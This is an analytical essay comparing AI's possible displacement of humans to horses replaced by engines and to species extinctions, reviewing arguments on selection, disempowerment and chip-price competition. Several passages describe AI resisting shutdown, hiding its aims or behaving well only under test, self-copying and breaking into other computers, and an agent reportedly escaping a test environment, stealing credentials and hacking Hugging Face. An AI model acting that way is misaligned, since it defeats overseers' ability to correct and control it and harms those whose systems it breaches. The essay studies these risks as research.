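Y = A × L^α × K₁^(1−α) + B × K₂

Y is total output, L is labour, K₁ is the equipment that people use and K₂ is the fully automatic machinery. A and B measure how good each technology is, and α is usually taken as about two-thirds. Investors put their money wherever it earns more, so as B rises, workers get less equipment. If A grows by a per cent a year and B by b per cent, wages grow by roughly 1.5a − 0.5b per cent, so they rise only if a is more than a third of b. If a is 2 and b is 10, wages fall by about 2 per cent a year and halve in 35 years. In this very simple model, the outcome depends on how fast the two technologies improve relative to each other, and no economic law determines that in advance.

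Others reply that people differ from horses in ways that matter more than the value of their labour. In *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* (2015), Brynjolfsson and McAfee point out that people can own capital, vote and revolt. They say Leontief missed important differences of this kind. That is a little unfair, since he wrote in 1979 that "human beings are not horses" because they can reason and vote. He wanted that power used to shorten working hours and support family incomes.

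Owning capital protects people, as Moravec's 1993 essay recognized, but ownership is very unequal. Brynjolfsson and McAfee cite Thomas Piketty's finding that the poorer half of a population generally owns little more than 5 per cent of its wealth. They suggest spreading the gains through a dividend like Alaska's, which paid each eligible resident $1,884 from the state's oil fund in 2014. Alaskans had voted to set up that fund, so in this case ownership's protection depended on the vote.

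People are also the customers. Horses worked to satisfy human wants, and nobody needed their work once engines could satisfy those wants better. Human workers serve human wants too, but sometimes what people want is another person. Brynjolfsson and McAfee, who mention teachers, coaches, therapists and actors, consider this preference the strongest reason to expect human work to continue. Today's horses also have jobs that require a horse, such as racing, but those jobs support less than a quarter as many animals as the United States had in 1918. Demand for human company may be much larger than demand for riding, but customers can pay for it only if they still have an income.

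The comparison is weakest on population. Horse numbers fell because owners stopped breeding animals they couldn't profit from. Employers don't decide how many children people have, so a fall in the demand for labour would not reduce the human population in the same way. It could make people poorer, and those with no other income or support could be unable to buy what they need to live.

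## What people have argued about AI from these replacements

People have cited past extinctions both as a warning about AI and as a reason not to worry. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues cited them as a reason not to worry in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* in 2023. They were responding to a statement in which the Center for AI Safety, a research group, called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

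### AI's dependence on people

Richards and his co-authors, who work in computer science and neuroscience, reject the idea that more intelligent species naturally eliminate less intelligent ones. In the Late Devonian, for example, the spread of plants probably helped cause a mass extinction by changing the atmosphere, and many of the animals that died were presumably more intelligent than plants. They know of no species besides humans that has eliminated a less intelligent one. The foxes that Europeans took to Australia may be a counterexample, though nobody has shown that foxes succeeded because they were cleverer than their prey.

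They list three ways in which one species can end another, and argue that none of them applied to AI:

| Way of ending a species | Why it did not apply to AI in 2023 | What could change that |
|---|---|---|
| Competing for resources | People supply AI with its energy, materials and chips | Machines take over the whole supply chain |
| Hunting or over-consumption | AI cannot physically hunt people | AI gains control of weapons of mass destruction |
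| Altering the climate or habitat | AI's carbon emissions were tiny beside those of construction and transport | People build far more data centres |

The condition in the first row is hard to meet, because machines would have to do the mining, shipping and trading, build and maintain the power plants, make the chips, construct the data centres and lay the cables. Richards and colleagues argue that until machines can do all this, a superintelligent AI would recognize that it needs people as much as people need oxygen-producing plants, and would try to preserve them. They expect automation on that scale to take a long time and to give people many chances to intervene.

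One reply is that AI's dependence on people can end. Companies save money by automating each step, and governments that fear a rival have a reason to hand over more of their infrastructure to AI. People can intervene only if they notice the danger and agree to act, and a system that could plan better than they do might hide its aims or persuade them to help.

The comparison with plants also gives reason to worry. People need oxygen but don't need every plant, so they have cleared vast forests. Likewise, an AI that needed ten million miners, electricians and engineers would have no practical reason to protect the other eight billion people. Even those ten million would not gain a say in what the AI did just because it needed them.

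AI's dependence on people has weakened since 2023, but unevenly. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in November 2026 that public models succeed about half the time on some tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. In March 2025 the limit was about an hour. These are largely software tasks like those in AI research, so AI now needs less human help to improve its own programs. Physical work has changed much less, and people still build and repair the mines, power stations and chip factories that AI relies on. Richards and colleagues expected robotics to lag for a reason that still holds: anyone can copy a program almost instantly, but somebody has to build each robot.

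### The argument from mammoths and extinct relatives

In *Paleontological study of extinctions supports AI as a existential threat to humanity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the user kpurens drew the opposite lesson from extinctions. Kpurens argues that humans quickly caused extinctions on every continent they settled, mainly among large mammals that competed with them, and that an AI more intelligent than humans might therefore drive us extinct.

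There is good evidence that humans caused these extinctions, but the post gets the mechanism wrong, because most of them probably came from hunting, not competition. AI would have no reason to hunt people for food, so a closer parallel would be an AI that used up something people need, or killed people because they were in its way. The extinctions do show that a capable newcomer can eliminate other species without intending to, and perhaps without noticing.

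The post ends with two hopeful cases. Africa lost fewer large animals, perhaps because they had evolved alongside humans, and dogs have prospered as our partners. But African animals had hundreds of thousands of years to adapt, whereas AI models change within months. People cannot evolve that fast, so they would have to adapt through laws and habits. Dogs are a mixed example because people control their breeding and have killed many aggressive ones. Humans in the same position might be safe and well fed but would no longer control their future.

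A commenter on the post adds that *Homo sapiens* is the last survivor of perhaps a dozen human-like species. The commenter writes that "we" outcompeted all the others and will probably suffer the fate of *Ardipithecus*, *Paranthropus* or *Homo habilis* if AI becomes ecologically competitive with us. But *Homo sapiens* evolved about 300,000 years ago, long after those three disappeared, so our species can't have eliminated them. Earlier members of our lineage might have, but the climate also changed many times over those millions of years. Our lack of close living relatives is also weak evidence that we killed them, because most species that have ever lived are extinct.

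The Neanderthals are a better example, since they disappeared soon after *Homo sapiens* settled in Europe. Their case also weakens the argument that AIs wouldn't take over because violence brings losses to the attacker, trade is often better, and AIs would be too divided to act together. *Homo sapiens* risked the same losses, could have traded and was never united, yet the Neanderthals still died out. This shows that one intelligent population can die out after another arrives, but not that this usually happens. There is also little evidence that Neanderthals were less intelligent than *Homo sapiens*.

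### Does natural selection act on AI?

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, bases his argument on evolutionary theory instead of particular extinctions. Hendrycks, who works at the Center for AI Safety, uses three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out for natural selection:

1. Variation: individuals differ from one another.
2. Retention: later versions resemble earlier ones.
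3. Differential fitness: some variants spread faster than others.

None of these requires genes or even living things. AI systems vary because companies and armies want different ones. Developers build new models from older ones, or at least reuse their designs and training data. Popular systems get copied, while others disappear. Web browsers evolved in much the same way, and Google Chrome's competitors ended up copying it.

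Hendrycks then argues that selection will favour selfish AI. Suppose one company tells its AI agents never to break the law, and another tells its agents not to get caught. The second company's agents have more options, so they will sometimes earn more, and other companies will copy them. Agents that resist being switched off, or that persuade their supervisors to trust them, should also last longer. Each company may prefer a safer system but fear losing business to less careful rivals. This could happen very fast, because evolution depends on the number of generations, and millions of AI generations could fit into one human lifetime.

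Hendrycks calls an AI's behaviour "selfish" if it spreads the AI's information at the expense of others, whatever the AI intends. Even an AI that takes over a task and leaves somebody jobless often counts. The claim that AIs will be selfish in this sense is much weaker than the claim that they will want to dominate people, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

### Domesticated or feral?

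Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI may meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dogs meet them too, since they vary, resemble their parents, and differ in how many puppies they have. But for many breeds, people chose which dogs would have puppies, and they chose obedient ones. The outcome therefore depends on who controls reproduction. A population is domesticated when people control its reproduction, but if it escapes their control, it becomes feral and blind natural selection takes over.

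AI also evolves less blindly than animals do. Engineers can predict some effects of a change before they make it, redesign a system from scratch, and borrow ideas from unrelated systems. Above all, they can discard systems that behave badly. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) makes a similar argument and concludes that people select AI for usefulness, which tends to make it submissive. It argues that flattery is a more realistic danger than domination, because an AI that agrees with everything can strengthen a user's unhealthy beliefs.

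A simple calculation shows where the two sides disagree. Suppose that 1 per cent of AI agents are willing to break rules, and that companies copy these agents 10 per cent more often than law-abiding ones. In each generation, people detect some of the rule-breakers and delete them. After g generations, the ratio of rule-breakers to law-abiding agents is:

R = R₀ × [(1 + s)(1 − c)]^g

R₀ is the starting ratio (here 1 to 99), s is the rule-breakers' copying advantage (here 0.1), and c is the share of rule-breakers that people delete each generation.

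| Share of rule-breakers deleted per generation | Rule-breakers after 100 generations |
|---|---|
| None | 99 per cent of all agents |
| 5 per cent | 45 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 0.4 per cent |
| 20 per cent | Almost none |

The rule-breakers die out if people delete more than about 9 per cent of them each generation. Imperfect screening can therefore be enough when the advantage of breaking rules is small. If breaking rules doubled how fast an agent copied itself, people would have to delete more than half. Hendrycks in effect expects a large advantage and poor screening, while Boudry and Friederich expect developers to screen well enough. Without screening, rule-breakers would make up half the population after 48 generations, which would take 24 years if a generation lasted six months, or seven weeks if it lasted a day.

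Screening might fail because an AI that understood the test could hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich reply that this objection assumes the selfishness it is supposed to explain, since only an AI that already cared about its survival would hide anything. But selection does not require the AI to care. If some models behave well only during tests, for whatever reason, developers will keep and copy them along with models that always behave well. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that domesticated AI need not be safe. An army could breed AI to kill, as people have bred some dogs to fight.

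In 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels warned in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* about AI that can evolve. According to Boudry's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), they distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which nobody does. Boudry agrees that an ecosystem of self-copying AI would be dangerous but thinks it is further away than they suggest.

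Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, answer that breeding can go wrong too. As AI grows more complex, breeders can judge it only by how it behaves, and tests of behaviour may miss rare but catastrophic failures. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly told to, or broke into other computers and copied themselves there. They note that this ability did not arise through evolution, but think it could let uncontrolled evolution begin.

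Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, points out that dog breeders also managed for thousands of years without understanding genetics. He argues that apparent deception in AI lacks the self-interest behind deception in animals, because deceiving people after its release does not affect whether an AI is propagated. That seems too strong, since developers choose which methods to reuse partly by how a model behaves. An AI that misleads someone also harms them whether or not it had a motive. One reader says in the comments that an agent running on OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment, stole credentials and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If that account is accurate, an agent can escape human control for a time without having evolved to do so.

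Boudry disagrees with the trio but supports their proposal to ban the release of self-copying agents. Rana and Singh (2026) add in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators would need a way to measure whether a system has become able to evolve.

Boudry also finds some comfort in biology, because parasites almost never kill off their host populations. A parasite that needs its host runs short of places to live as it kills hosts, which limits how many it kills. But this limit fails if the parasite can live in another species, just as scarcity of prey did not stop human hunters who had other food. It would not apply to AI systems that no longer needed people.

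### Could humans and AI use different resources?

In *The Limits to AIs*, a 2026 essay he wrote with the AI model Claude, Bardi applies Gause's experiment directly to AI. He thinks AI will compete with people mainly for land, because it needs electricity and the easiest large source is sunlight. Solar panels could then displace farms, so people risk being "paneled out". In the extreme case, panels would cover the Earth and almost nothing could live there.

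Bardi thinks something like a treeline will probably prevent this. Trees shade out grass in many places, but grass survives on mountains above the height where trees can grow. Solar panels work best in sunny deserts, where few people live. By his estimate, 30 to 40 per cent of the world's ice-free land is poor for solar power but decent for people. Space is better still for AI, because sunlight there delivers a constant 1,360 watts per square metre, compared with an average of about 200 at the best sites on Earth. He therefore expects AI to move most of its activity into orbit and get many of its minerals from the Moon, Mars and asteroids.

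The competition equations support part of this argument, because low overlap makes coexistence easier. But the newcomer's total effect on the incumbent (a₁₂N₂) also depends on the newcomer's numbers. An incumbent with a carrying capacity of 100 still disappears if a newcomer with a coefficient of only 0.01 grows beyond 10,000. An AI industry using energy from space could grow so large that even a slight need for the Earth's minerals would be ruinous for people.

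The boundary Bardi proposes also differs from a treeline because trees cannot live above a treeline, whereas solar panels still produce some power under cloud, as he acknowledges. AI would leave cloudy land alone only while better sites were cheaper. If orbit became practical after panels had covered much of the farmland, the move would come too late to save it. A species that finds a rich new habitat also doesn't necessarily abandon its old one.

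Even in the hopeful version, Bardi expects fewer people to remain, short of minerals and perhaps dependent on farming. He hopes AI will be merciful to them, but he calls that part of the essay highly speculative, and it draws on Ursula Le Guin's fiction, Shakespeare and religion.

### Losing influence without being attacked

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how humans could lose power to AI without being attacked, and even without AI systems coordinating with one another. Kulveit and his colleagues think economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and shop, but also because these institutions need them. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. In the United States, pay for labour has made up about 60 per cent of national income for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about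 70 per cent.

If AI can do the work more cheaply, companies and states need people less. A company that insists on human decisions loses business to one that doesn't. A state that collects most of its taxes from AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies can then use their wealth to influence the laws that might have restrained them, so each loss of human influence makes the others harder to reverse.

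Kulveit and colleagues extend this to culture. An ideology that harms its followers too badly tends to disappear with them, which limits how destructive a lasting ideology can be. If AI systems could spread ideas among themselves, a harmful ideology might survive without human followers, and the limit would fail for the same reason as the parasite's restraint.

They distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable and may grow richer, but they direct a shrinking part of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs. This could happen if AI outbids people for land, energy and raw materials, which is almost the same route as Moravec's. It could also happen if companies stop maintaining supply chains that only people use, because serving AI pays better.

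The early stages could look reassuring. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise while AI takes over some tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them. Similarly, railways increased demand for working horses before engines replaced them.

The argument depends on AI remaining cheaper and better than people across nearly all kinds of work, and on competition forcing everyone to use it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. Governments could act together to limit the competition, though Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for this. A state that doesn't need taxes from its citizens won't always neglect those citizens. Some oil-rich governments allow little political representation, but Norway was a democracy before it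 found oil and has remained one.

Kulveit and colleagues compare people in an AI-run economy to cattle on an industrial farm, fed and housed by systems they do not understand. Boudry and Friederich quote the novelist Samuel Butler, who made a similar comparison in 1863 when he predicted that people would become to machines what horses and dogs are to people.

### Has AI begun to price people out?

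Moravec predicted that robot industries would bid up matter, energy and space. How much one group of buyers can raise the price for everyone else depends on how easily suppliers can produce more. For modest changes, the effect is roughly:

p = x / (a + b)

Here p is the percentage rise in price, and x is the new buyers' demand as a percentage of the existing market. When the price rises by 1 per cent, supply grows by a per cent and the existing buyers cut back by b per cent. Suppose AI companies add demand equal to 10 per cent of the market, and b is 0.3:

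| Supply | a | Price rise | Reduction in other buyers' purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0 | 33 per cent | 10 per cent |
| Slow to expand | 0.2 | 20 per cent | 6 per cent |
| Easy to expand | 2 | 4 per cent | 1 per cent |

Moravec described a situation in which supply is fixed, so everything the new buyers get would otherwise have gone to somebody else. When supply can expand easily, the new buyers mostly get goods that nobody would otherwise have produced.

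Memory chips currently fit the middle row. *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* (Gangwar, 2026) reports a December forecast by the market research firm IDC. Supply agreements and AI orders now take about half the available capacity for the two main kinds of memory chip, which phones and computers also need. IDC expects the average smartphone price to rise by 28.7 per cent in 2026 and another 16.5 per cent in 2027, to $682, about 50 per cent more than in 2025.

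People who buy cheap phones will lose most. IDC expects manufacturers to sell about 180 million phones priced below $200 in 2027, down from 533 million in 2025. Apple's shipments should fall by only 2.8 per cent in 2027, while shipments of Android phones, which include most cheap ones, should fall by 15.8 per cent. Total revenue should rise slightly even though 314 million fewer phones will ship than in 2025.

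This is a real example of AI companies outbidding ordinary buyers for a scarce material. It also contradicts the claim by Richards and colleagues that AI does not compete with people because people supply it, since manufacturers can supply AI with chips that would otherwise have gone into phones.

But it is a mild example, because most people can put off replacing a phone for another year, which they can't do with food. The rise in the average price also overstates how much more a particular phone will cost, because the average goes up when cheap models disappear. IDC does still expect every major brand to raise prices by 10 to 30 per cent. The shortage should ease once manufacturers have built more capacity. IDC expects this in the second half of 2028, while some industry sources told reporters it could take until 2029 or 2030.

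Such forecasts change quickly. In August 2026, IDC forecast that smartphone shipments would fall 16.7 per cent that year (Popal, Jeronimo and Reith, 2026, *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026*). By December, it expected a 14 per cent fall but had cut its forecast for 2027 by 72 million phones.

Electricity would be a more serious test, because people need it for heating, cooking and clean water. Homes and data centres often share a grid, so both may pay more if demand grows faster than companies can build power stations and lines. Governments can prevent some of this by regulating household prices or making data centres pay for the new capacity. To show that Moravec's mechanism is at work, researchers would need to compare bills in places with many new data centres and places with few, after allowing for fuel prices and repairs to old lines, because a higher bill near a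 data centre could have other causes.

Land is closest to the top row, because nobody can make much more of it, but AI needs very little for now. At Bardi's figure of 200 watts of sunlight per square metre, solar panels that convert a fifth of it would produce 40 watts per square metre. A very large data centre that used a billion watts would need 25 square kilometres of panels, not counting the gaps between them. A thousand such centres would need 25,000 square kilometres, less than 0.2 per cent of the world's cropland. Competition for land could still become severe if growth continued, because after nine more doublings the panels would cover almost as much land as the world's crops.

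### Companies bidding for AI, and AI bidding for itself

People own the companies that are buying these memory chips. When these companies outbid someone who wants a phone, the extra money goes to the chip makers' workers and shareholders, and governments can tax it, so one group of people gains at the expense of another. A company also has a reason to stop buying when its AI no longer earns enough from customers, most of whom are still people or businesses that serve people.

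An AI that competed for itself, by contrast, would keep what it earned and spend it on more chips and power, and it would not need human customers if it could trade with other AIs. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that some AI systems may one day effectively own themselves. Moravec's robot industries come close to owning themselves, and his argument for human extinction is much stronger if they actually do.

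But human ownership does not make everyone safe. In the 18th and 19th centuries, many landlords in the Scottish Highlands evicted their tenants to make room for sheep. The sheep were domesticated and had no wish to dominate anyone, but the tenants still lost their land because sheep brought the landlords more money. The domestication argument therefore counters the fear that AI will seek power, but not Moravec's argument, because the market he describes could ruin people even if every machine in it were obedient.

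The two cases may also be hard to tell apart. If an AI makes a company's purchases too quickly for anyone to follow, and the shareholders have learned not to intervene, people own the company but no longer direct it. They could still spend its profits on food and housing for as long as the law protected their shares.

### How AI differs from a biological newcomer

Unlike the animals that crossed the Isthmus of Panama, which could feed themselves when they arrived, AI cannot yet maintain itself without people. The competition equations treat the newcomer's carrying capacity (K₂) as set by nature, but people set AI's carrying capacity by deciding how many chips and power stations to build.

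AI also differs from the newcomers in the fossil record because people design it. *Instrumental succession*, a 2026 article, stresses that natural selection shaped human goals to serve reproduction, while engineers build AI for other purposes. Engineers can therefore try to give AI aims that no animal has, such as accepting being switched off, though they may fail. Design can also increase competition, because AI companies have a commercial reason to make their products do as much of workers' jobs as possible, just as tractor makers had with the work of horses.

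AI models can be copied, which removes the limit that breeding rates placed on every biological invasion. An elephant population can grow by only a few per cent a year, whereas a company that has trained a model can run as many copies as its computers can hold, each with the full abilities of the original. But a company that controls all the copies can also withdraw a faulty model everywhere at once, which nobody could do with the fox.

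Courts and governments can fine or tax AI's owners, or order them to stop. Ownership also gives powerful people a reason to defend AI's expansion, whereas no one had an interest in the northern mammals' success in Pliocene South America.

AI can also improve greatly within months, while the animals in a replacement usually changed over thousands of generations. A measurement of how much AI and human work overlap may be out of date by the time it appears. Fast change also gives people less time to adapt. They can change jobs, laws and taxes much faster than a species can evolve, but passing a law or retraining a workforce often takes years, and a developer may release several new models in that time.
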